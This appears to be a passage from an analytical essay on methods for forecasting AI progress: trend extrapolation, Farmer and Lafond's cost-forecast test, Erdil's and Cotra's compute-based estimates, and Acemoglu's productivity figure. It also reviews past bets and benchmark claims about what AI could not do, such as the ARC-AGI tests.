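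His list also has a gap of 43 years, between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone using Lindy's law in 1976 would have given the next landmark a 50% chance of arriving by 1985 and a 21% chance of arriving in 2010 or later, so the formula does allow for such long waits. But backpropagation appeared in its modern form during that gap, and counting it as a landmark gives shorter waits.

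The risk of ending may rise with age more for trends than for inventions. If progress depends on spending that doubles every year, seven more years of it will require 128 times as much money, and at some point nobody will be able to pay. Astral Codex Ten mentions that forecasters who study data centres and budgets think companies can sustain the current growth rate for another few years. That is some evidence about AI itself, so it should count for more than a rule based only on the trend's age. Ord likewise treats Lindy's law as a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only an age, and a worse one as other information comes in.

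Even for something that lasted a long time, the law predicts the end date accurately only for a short time. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* considers applying the law every year to bathing machines, the wheeled huts from which people entered the sea between about 1735 and the 1920s. In 1830 the machines were 95 years old, so the median prediction was that they would disappear in 1925, which was about right. By 1900 the median prediction was 2065. Similarly, someone who applied the law to the airspeed record in 1976 would have expected another seventy years of progress.

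### Whether a new technique would resume where the old one stopped

Alexander's boldest claim is that if LLMs did stop improving, progress would resume from where they had stopped, and at the same rate. He expects this to happen after a few months of confusion in which the leading companies try out ideas they already have. Extrapolating from LLMs would therefore work even if LLMs turned out to be a dead end.

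He has a good reason to expect a short delay. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and he thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up. Today's large data centres already exist, so developers could use a new technique to train a very large model almost at once. This assumes that the technique would run well on existing hardware, as the transformer did. If it needed a different kind of chip, manufacturers might take years to design and produce one.

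New techniques sometimes start below the level the old ones have reached. The first jet aircraft, which flew in 1939, was slower than the best propeller planes of that year. Jets could take over in 1945 because engineers had spent years developing them before propellers reached their limit. In AI, researchers in statistical learning started on different problems from those expert systems had addressed. A 1990s spam filter did something useful that earlier systems could not, but it could not recommend antibiotics as the expert system MYCIN had. A graph of performance at medical advice would therefore have shown a long pause.

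Reasoning models fit Alexander's claim much better. Developers built them by further training existing LLMs, which kept what they had already learned. The more an advance can reuse existing models, the shorter the interruption is likely to be, so progress could resume very quickly if the next advance also builds on LLMs. But a commenter on Astral Codex Ten used Byrnes's argument to suggest that a system capable of continual learning would have to learn that way from the start. Such a system might use the same chips and text as an LLM but be unable to inherit its abilities. Another commenter doubted Byrnes's reasons for ruling out adding continual learning to LLMs, and replied that developers might be able to do it.

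For the trend to continue, the ideas behind the next technique also have to exist already. Somebody at one of the companies may well have thought of a solution that combines familiar ideas, but a few months of intense searching may not produce a radically new concept of the kind Popper had in mind. Even a prompt replacement might not progress at the old rate, since it would have its own S-curve. Kurzweil's graph suggests that progress can continue at the same rate through such changes, but it is a single case.

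### Farmer and Lafond's test

Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolation on many technologies at once. They let *y*ₜ be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*, and assumed that

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

This is a random walk with drift. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage pushes costs above the trend this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher cost instead of returning to the old trend line.

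To forecast τ years ahead, they calculated the average change over the last *m* years and extended it from the latest cost. The expected squared error is

*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated drift, which grows with every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when τ equals *m*. When the forecast covers more years than the data, the drift error matters more. With five years of changes, the part in brackets is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of that number, so it is about three times as large for the longer forecast.

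Farmer and Lafond then tested their method on past data. For each of 53 technologies, most of them industrial chemicals, they used only six years of costs at a time to forecast up to twenty years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with time almost exactly as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Adding some correlation between one year's shock and the next corrected this. The forecasts were not significantly too optimistic or too pessimistic up to eleven years ahead. At longer ranges, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Using longer histories, up to the sixteen years they tested, made the forecasts better, which suggests that the rates of improvement were fairly stable.

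Farmer and Lafond left sudden changes of trend in the data, so their error estimates allow for such changes. They also used no information about the techniques behind each cost. Their study is probably the best evidence for the third view, but it covers the costs of individual products, while Kurzweil and Alexander make claims about what happens when one kind of product replaces another.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly improved over the full period, which favours extrapolation. Nuclear power was one of those removed, and a forecaster in its early years could not have known that it would fail to improve clearly. The results therefore show how well trends continue among technologies that did improve, but are less useful for judging whether a young technology will be one of them. Technologies that improved faster also had more erratic costs,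 which is a reason to expect wide forecast errors in a field moving as quickly as AI.

Their forecast for solar panels shows how large the errors can be. They used 33 years of price changes to project that panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year. Their formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. By late 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for about 10 cents per watt, well below the central forecast for that year but within its range.

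Farmer and Lafond had much less success with the amount of solar power in use, one of Alexander's examples. They noted that a simple extrapolation would have solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, compared with an International Energy Agency scenario of 16% of electricity by 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of electricity and a much smaller share of energy. The extrapolation was far too high, and the agency's figure now looks too low. They had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

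*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested Wright's law, which says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Forecasts using Wright's law were only slightly better than those based on time, and the two methods usually made errors in the same direction. Exponential growth in production would explain the similar errors, because each year would add about the same percentage to the total. The two methods would give different forecasts if production slowed. AI companies have increased their use of computing power so quickly that it is similarly hard to separate the effect of more computing from the passage of time. If they stopped increasing it, someone extrapolating by date would expect AI to keep improving at the old rate, while someone extrapolating by computing power would expect progress to slow.

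## The view that forecasts should start from the difficulty of tasks

If every AI system fails a task completely, a forecaster has no progress to extrapolate. Ege Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI newsletter, March 2025) proposes starting instead from what the task requires: how much computation a human brain uses for it, how much training data exists, and how many resources it takes to check whether an attempt succeeded.

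Erdil thinks extrapolation often works better for predicting how fast AI will improve at tasks it already does passably. He prefers to reason from difficulty when current systems can't do a task at all or do it very badly. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from these tasks, so he thinks people who only extrapolate will greatly underestimate that value.

He may even trust extrapolation too much on familiar tasks. In the same month, Benjamin Todd published figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) now says those figures were too low.

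Part of the problem that Erdil describes comes from extrapolating progress in a straight line. Suppose systems score 1% on a new robotics benchmark one year and 2% the next. If they gain one percentage point a year, they will need another 88 years to reach 90%. But their odds of success have roughly doubled, and if the odds keep doubling every year, as on an S-curve, systems will reach 90% in about nine years. The economist Robin Hanson used something like the straight-line method in 2012. He asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, and concluded that the rest would take a century or longer.

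A better curve helps only once a score has begun to rise. Alexander's kind of extrapolation avoids part of this problem, because he extends the overall rate of progress and expects the techniques to change. But forecasting when AI will do a specific new task still requires judging how hard that task is.

### Economic forecasts from earlier waves

Erdil's main evidence is a series of economic analyses that fitted the AI of their time. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. Erdil quotes them as saying that computers depend on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, and will therefore do best where success is measurable and easy to evaluate. Deep learning overturned the first part, since nobody writes the rules by which an LLM summarises a contract. The second part has proved much more accurate,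 as reasoning models have improved most where a program can check their answers. Erdil agrees that clear criteria still matter because they make reinforcement learning easier.

The passage is also only part of Frey and Osborne's argument. They discussed machine learning at length and expected creative work, social skill and physical dexterity to be the main obstacles to automation. This was an early attempt at Erdil's own method, because they were asking what made the tasks hard. Robots still struggle with ordinary household objects, as they expected, but image generators and LLMs were producing passable pictures and verse within ten years.

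*Prediction Machines* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, describes AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. This description fit the supervised learning of the 2010s, in which a network learned from labelled examples to estimate, for instance, whether a borrower would repay a loan. Erdil says that generative AI made this framing obsolete. That seems a little harsh, because an LLM does predict the next token. But a manager who read the book in 2018 and listed every prediction the company relied on probably would not have included writing its software. The framing was broad enough to still apply when the technique changed, but for the same reason it was little help in foreseeing what the new technique would do.

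Erdil's third example is a table of what AI could do, which Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. Each row paired an input with a simple output. For example, given a photograph, AI could detect whether it contained a face, and given an advertisement, it could predict whether a user would click on it. Erdil points out that the table did not include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities that people noticed most by 2025.

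Ng was describing the present, so the omissions were mistakes only if a reader used the table as a forecast. One row was translating an English sentence into French. The following year, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer and tested it on that task. A reader of the table could easily have predicted better translation, but had no reason to think that a translation program's design would lead to systems that write software.

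### Acemoglu's estimate

The most influential of Erdil's examples is the work of Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Erdil reconstructs the calculation from these inputs:

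- LLMs could affect about 20% of American work, measured by wages.
- Automation would be worth paying for in about 23% of those cases, a share that comes from a study of computer vision.
- Companies would save about 30% of the labour cost of each automated task. Labour makes up about half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.

Multiplying the first two gives the share of tasks that companies would automate:

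0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%.

If a task costs 15% less, the same money buys 1/0.85 times as much of it, a gain of about 17.6%. The effect on the whole economy over ten years is therefore

4.6% × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%.

Acemoglu's first version gave a maximum of 0.71%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Most of the difference comes from Erdil's last step. Hulten's theorem uses the cost saving itself, which gives 4.6% × 15%, or 0.69%. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, while many others depend on context and have no objective measure of success for a system to learn from. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu's figure is now about 0.55%.

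A new technique would most obviously change the 20%, because that figure describes what LLMs can do. But changing it alone has a small effect. If AI could affect 60% of work and the other inputs stayed the same, the gain would be 2.4%, and at 100% it would be 4%. If AI could affect 60% of work, half of that was worth automating, and the saving doubled to 30% of total cost, the gain would be about 13%, although the theorem is less accurate for changes this large.

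A new technique might well improve all three inputs at once. A system that needs less supervision could do more tasks, and each would be cheaper and more worthwhile to automate. Erdil is therefore right that Acemoglu should not hold these numbers fixed for ten years. But his argument is mostly about what AI will be able to do. To forecast a large economic effect by the mid-2030s, he also has to show that companies will adopt new systems quickly.

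### Acemoglu's defence

Acemoglu emphasises adoption. In Time's *The Case for a “Wait-and-See” Approach to AI*, he said he expected no occupation to disappear by 2030. Asked whether this was because of the technology's limits or because companies would be slow to use it, he answered "Both." He also claims little precision, calling his figure of 5% of tasks "no more than a guesstimate" in Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon*.

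He explained his reasoning again in an essay for *The Humanist Review*, a Microsoft AI magazine. Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* reports that the magazine's first issue came out in July 2026. According to Inc. Russia, he wrote in the essay that the 20% was his estimate of what AI would be able to automate by the end of the 2020s. He expected businesses to automate only a quarter of that work within ten years, given how slowly they had adopted electricity and computers. The first power stations in New York and London opened in the early 1880s, but only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s.

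On this account, Acemoglu had already allowed for several years of technical progress, so Erdil's summary of his forecast as "LLMs, but better" is not entirely fair. However, Acemoglu seems to have changed his reason for his figure of a quarter. It originally came from a study of what was worth automating with computer vision, and he now justifies it by the history of electricity. Either reason could be sound, but the figure deserves some suspicion because it stayed the same when its justification changed.

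Acemoglu also admits that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but he thinks his forecast is holding because few applications have changed how companies produce things. He gives the example of the dictation program Dragon, which he has used since 1997. One version was advertised as 99% accurate, but the remaining errors could change the meaning of a sentence, so he had to reread every letter. A system can therefore be very good at a task and save much less labour than its accuracy suggests.

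In Mint's *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda*, Acemoglu concedes that major breakthroughs may come sooner than he expects, but notes that insiders have often predicted them before. In 1970 Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. This history is a good reason to distrust confident dates from AI researchers, but it is less helpful for deciding whether 5% is the right number.

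Acemoglu and Erdil agree about more than Erdil's essay suggests. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and Erdil could accept that. They disagree about how likely such a system is before the forecast period ends in about 2034. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with a timetable for adoption, and warns that new developments in AI could change its estimates significantly. This sensible warning leaves readers to judge how likely those developments are.

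### Erdil's estimate from the human brain

Erdil's own estimate starts from the fact that human brains can already do the tasks in question. He lists four things that should be enough to build a neural network that does what a brain does:

1. About 10¹⁵ operations per second to run it, which is roughly what researchers think a brain performs. An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.
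2. About 10²⁴ operations to train it, because a person lives for about a billion (10⁹) seconds by the age of 30, and 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴.
3. A training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit based on the size of the human genome, and discoverable with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations of evolutionary search.
4. As much training data as a person receives while growing up.

Erdil believes that developers can already meet the first, second and fourth conditions for most tasks. They passed 10²⁴ training operations only about two years before he wrote. Since AI had still not overtaken people in many fields, he concluded that developers lacked the algorithm. The question is how much they will need to search to find it.

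He sets the upper limit at 10⁴⁵ operations, based on how much useful computation the laws of thermodynamics would have allowed during the whole of evolution. For the lower limit, he takes the computation that people have already spent on AI, which he puts between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations. He then spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase in total computation has the same chance of being the one that succeeds. He expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which is three tenfold increases. Starting from 10³⁰, the chance of success is

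3 / (45 − 30) = 20%.

If the starting point is 10²⁶, the probability is 3/19, or about 16%. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for the model being wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the system, and could spread the cost of training over millions of copies.

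The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If researchers were sure to find the algorithm within 10³⁶ operations, the first figure would be 50% instead of 20%. The result also depends on the choice of an even spread. Lindy's law is an equally simple rule, but applying it to computation instead of years would give an absurd 99.9% chance of success by the time the total had grown a thousandfold.

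Even 10⁴⁵ might not be enough. Evolution had a whole planet for testing designs, and a computer search would need some substitute for it. Evolution may also have been very lucky, since people can ask about the origin of intelligence only on a planet where it appeared. But researchers search less blindly than evolution because they can read each other's papers and work out why an experiment failed, so they might need vastly less computation. Erdil's number therefore mainly shows that someone with little idea how hard the search is should not put the chance close to zero.

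His estimate also clarifies the dispute with Acemoglu. If human-level AI has even a 10% chance of arriving in time to affect the economy by 2034, and would raise productivity by 50% if it did, that possibility adds five percentage points to the probability-weighted average gain. A gain of under 1% could therefore be the most likely outcome and still be far below that average.

Erdil uses the same reasoning to predict the order in which AI will master tasks. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but scientific reasoning has had very little time to evolve. Erdil therefore expects AI to catch up with people in science before it catches up in physical skills. The study behind Acemoglu's 20%, by contrast, treated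 a task's need for scientific skill as a sign that LLMs would have trouble with it.

Events since then mostly favour Erdil. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, while robots are still clumsy in an ordinary kitchen. But mathematics is also unusually easy to check and has plenty of written training material, so someone who knew how reasoning models are trained could have made the same prediction without considering evolution.

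### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made a much more detailed forecast of this kind in 2020, while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her report became known as "biological anchors" because she estimated how much computation AGI would need by making several comparisons with biology. One was with the human brain, in different versions depending on whether an AI had to plan over seconds, hours or years. Another was with the computation performed by all the animal brains in evolutionary history, nearly all of it by worms called nematodes. She gave each estimate a weight and combined them.

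She then estimated when developers would have that much *effective* computation, meaning the number of operations adjusted for how efficiently their algorithms use them. Her median date for AGI was in the 2050s. Alexander judges this about twenty years too late in his February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten). Nobody has built AGI yet, so he is comparing her date with what informed people now expect, which could also be wrong.

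The odd-looking comparisons with animals did little harm to the forecast. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible would barely change the result. Cotra was also fairly close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would become cheaper. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers learn to get the same performance from less computation. She assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated about 200%.

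Cotra relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match the 2012 ImageNet winner halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress in her forecast because researchers could work directly on recognising photographs, but not yet on improving a system that would transform the world. Later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. It also found slower progress on easy tasks where researchers had already made the obvious improvements, which by then included matching the 2012 network.

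Alexander says the forecast had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, a trillionfold increase from the computation used for GPT-3. If effective computation grows by a factor of *g* each year, this increase takes 12/log₁₀(*g*) years. He says Cotra expected growth of about 3.6-fold a year. The table changes only the assumption about algorithms.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective computation per year | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
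|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, Cotra's assumption | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 68%, the rate in her main source | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| 200%, Epoch AI's later figure | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |

Cotra's own date was later than the first row partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades. Even so, changing one input moves the date by nine years. Cotra said she had spent less time on that input than on any other main part of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness at the time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that she had used single values where she should have used ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median.

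A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else, perhaps without noticing, to keep a date that sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that hers was the only real study available and that most of the other inputs had proved about right, which left little room for adjustment. The commenter answered that when Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, she gave around five reasons, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. Her revision shows that the model had enough adjustable parts to produce quite different dates, but not that she adjusted them to fit social pressure.

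### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other will need. For example, nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts just because a brain runs on about 20 watts.

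This objection has some historical support. In 1988 Moravec put the brain's computing power at about 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. They reached that figure in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to make them think like a person. Estimates of the brain's computing power also vary widely. In 1999 Kurzweil put it at about 10¹⁶ operations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2029. His figure is a thousand times Moravec's, so computers that double in power every two years would take about twenty years longer to reach it.

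Yudkowsky also expected a new technique to make Cotra's calculations irrelevant before the 2050s. He compared this to flight, since no amount of engine power would have helped someone in 1900 who did not understand how to control an aeroplane. He thought AGI would come earlier than Cotra said, because either deep learning would succeed sooner or researchers would probably find something better first.

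Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error, but he attributes the error to deep learning improving faster than she expected. He does not regard reasoning models as the kind of new technique Yudkowsky had in mind. Measuring effective computation has worked well since 2020, which Yudkowsky's argument gave little reason to expect. But it may have worked because researchers kept using the same basic technique, so its success during one wave does not refute Yudkowsky's objection about the next.

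Yudkowsky's objection applies less to Erdil than to Cotra, because Erdil uses the brain to show how much would be sufficient and does not claim that AI will need that much. Developers might find a method that needs far less. But Erdil's third condition is an algorithm nobody has found, so a forecaster still has to estimate when somebody will find it, which is the difficulty Popper raised.

### Assumptions that depend on the current wave

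A forecaster who reasons from the difficulty of tasks does not have to rely on what AI can do today. In 2016, such a forecaster would not have concluded from Ng's table that programming was out of reach, because people program using ordinary brains and have published a great deal of code. The method therefore avoids the mistake that Erdil finds in the economic analyses.

A forecast that starts from the difficulty of tasks still depends on the current wave of AI techniques, because its assumptions come from them. Erdil and Cotra both treat computation as the main resource, which is natural for people who have watched neural networks improve as developers made them larger. In 1980, the builders of an expert system would have said they needed more knowledge from specialists, and a forecast of AI's progress might have counted rules. Judgements about data have the same weakness. A task with few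 written examples looks hard if AI learns mainly from text, but it might be much easier for the kind of system LeCun proposes, which learns from video.

Cotra's mistake shows that an assumption can be out of date even when the basic technique stays the same. She took her rate of algorithmic progress from image recognition, the most prominent use of deep learning in the 2010s, and applied it to the LLM era. Today's forecasters may be repeating the error by applying the rate from LLMs to whatever comes next.

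But a reader can find and replace an assumption of this kind, as the table of dates shows. That is much harder with a general impression that future AI will resemble today's chatbots. A forecaster can also give each assumption a range. If algorithmic progress could be anywhere between 30% and 200% a year, the simplified calculation gives dates from 2033 to 2042, before including any other uncertainty. Part of that range should allow for a technique that needs much less computation, and part for an obstacle that more computation will not overcome. The forecaster has to judge how likely each is, with almost no help from brain measurements.

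## How claims that AI cannot do something have turned out

If present failures show where a technique will stop, people who study those failures should be fairly good at predicting what AI will not do. Checking their record requires knowing what each claim covered. A claim may cover one system, such as GPT-3, one technique, such as training a network only on text, or all AI up to some date. A new product can disprove a claim about all AI without disproving a claim about a technique, which is why the people making these claims and their critics often disagree about who was right. The fairest tests are claims whose terms both sides agreed on before anyone knew the outcome.

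### Two bets

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things in a request but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander guessed that a few months of research would fix this. A reader, Vitor, replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete" (as hard as building human-level AI) because such systems had no internal model of the world.

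Vitor's reasoning was about a technique, but his bet with Alexander covered every image generator. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on 1 June 2025 they would give the best available generator five prompts and make ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if at least three of the prompts produced an image correct in every detail.

DALL-E 2 scored zero out of five. In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won the bet with Google's Imagen, but professional raters at the data-labelling company Surge gave it only one out of five, and he withdrew the claim. In January 2024 Surge gave DALL-E 3 a score of two. Alexander later gave a three to pictures that Google's Imagen 3 had made in December 2024, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave the model a four, so the grading was partly a matter of opinion. On 1 June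 2025 GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and the judge, the writer Gwern, ruled that Alexander had won.

Vitor's claim was wrong if AI was still below human level in June 2025. Alexander won the bet but was partly wrong about how. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he predicted that a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger but "otherwise basically no different" would solve these problems within a year or two. DALL-E 3 failed, and GPT-4o succeeded. DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, whereas OpenAI described GPT-4o as an LLM that generates images itself. The critics could fairly say that the solution needed a change of technique, though a much smaller one than Vitor had in mind. GPT-4o failed a harder prompt with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven holding a key.

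The economist Bryan Caplan made the other bet in January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, he reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029.

Three months later GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had almost failed. Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As in six would be

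6 × 0.5⁶ + 0.5⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%.

His earlier expectations therefore implied about an 89% chance that he would win. After GPT-4's result, he put his chance at 10–15%, which implies roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

Caplan considered whether GPT-4 had seen the old exam and his answers during training, so in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) he tried it on an exam for a course he had never taught. It got the highest mark in the class. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, also gave it an A on the first exam but was not yet sure it could win the bet. By February 2025, a prediction market listed on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put Caplan's chance of winning at 7%.

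A reader had pointed out under Caplan's original post that someone who always predicts a new technology will disappoint may be right 95% of the time, but will miss every technology that transforms the world. The base rate was a sensible starting point, but it did not help Caplan distinguish AI from the technologies that do disappoint.

Barnett had been too cautious himself. He and Tamay Besiroglu had bet that no more than one of several milestones would occur by the end of 2025. According to the bet's market page, the milestones included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a score above 80% on a set of competition programming problems, and a robot that washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed. Barnett later expected to lose, and wrote that he had not realised past trends implied that result. AI systems did reach the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July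 2025, while household robots remained slow and clumsy. A list written in advance is useful because it lets readers check which milestones AI has not reached as well as which it has.

### Questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong

In January 2020, Marcus published a set of simple questions that GPT-2 had failed. For example, it gave five as the total of two trophies plus another. Marcus drew a conclusion about the technique from this one system's failures. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he called GPT-2 a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published similar tests of GPT-3. In one, a thirsty person pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

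In June 2022 Alexander gave the same prompts to an improved version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven of nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly he marked them, and scored four and a half out of six on the GPT-3 prompts. He concluded that each failure Marcus identified tended to disappear within a year or two, but said this did not disprove Marcus's claim that LLMs lack something important.

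Alexander had retested only questions that GPT-3 had failed, so he could find improvements but not new mistakes. Davis and Marcus's reply, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), reran about 80 examples, including ones GPT-3 had got right. Its success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. Asked how many frogs are on a log that starts with six, loses two and gains three, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

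Retesting past failures can suggest progress even without any. If a model's answers vary at random and it gets each question right half the time, it will pass about half of its old failures on the next attempt. Even the five-point gain that Davis and Marcus found could be due to chance, since the standard error for samples of this size is about seven points, but they also noticed that the 2022 model's answers were much less bizarre.

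Alexander's forecast turned out better than his evidence for it. Later, in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one person defended the claim that training on more data would not by itself solve hallucinations (confident false statements) and reasoning. Another replied that models now handled all of the GPT-2 examples perfectly well. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus says that his complaint about GPT-2 was that it lacked a reliable model of the world, and that he stands by it. The examples did not predict well what later systems would fail at, but correct answers to them do not settle whether Marcus's diagnosis was right.

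In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun argued that babies learn how the world works mainly by observing it. He gave the example of putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text explained this, so a system trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it was.

This claim was about a technique and had no time limit, and it proved wrong within about a year. GPT-3.5, the text-trained model behind the first ChatGPT, could answer the question. Most of its training text dated from before the interview, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer from LeCun. A model can learn a physical rule from text that never states it. Many stories describe people carrying trays or pushing carts, and what happens to the things on them.

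### The three ARC-AGI benchmarks

A critic who designs a whole benchmark leaves less room for argument than one who picks a few questions. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. He thought a high score on a familiar kind of task showed little about intelligence, because a system could reach it by training on similar tasks. Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every enclosed area, and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from task to task, so memorising old answers does not help much.

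The scores below come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model sees.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at or near launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Working out a new rule from a few examples | GPT-3: 0% (2020) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | Combining rules and applying them according to context | Best reasoning models: under 5% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) |
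| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026, Standard harness | Exploring games without instructions | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | The same games | No launch score | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% (September 2026) |

Making LLMs larger barely raised scores on the first benchmark. GPT-4o, a far more capable model than GPT-3, scored only about 5% in 2024 when it answered directly. In June that year Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each task and kept those that reproduced the example grids. This raised its score on hidden tasks to about 43% without changing its weights.

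The next large gain came from reasoning training. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public practice tasks, but not on the hidden tasks used for scoring. Chollet had argued that LLMs would not learn to handle new tasks just by getting larger. He accepted o3 as a real advance, and said that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced its result. His claim about larger LLMs therefore still held, but a forecaster who had used it in June 2024 to predict that all AI would stay near 5% would have been badly wrong by the end of December.

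Chollet and his colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist this kind of brute-force search while staying manageable for people. At least two people had solved each task in no more than two attempts. LLMs without reasoning training scored 0%. In December 2025 the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% with software that had the model check and revise its answers. Two months later Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's version of the model for long reasoning, reached 84.6%. Google has not published enough about how it trained these models for outsiders to tell how much of the gain came from scale, reasoning training or practice on similar puzzles.

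ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can complete every game. The score depends on efficiency as well as completion. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a skilled human needed by the number the AI used, and squares the result. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human to finish a level gets 1% for it. The best model, which scored 0.5% at launch, may therefore have finished more than one level in 200.

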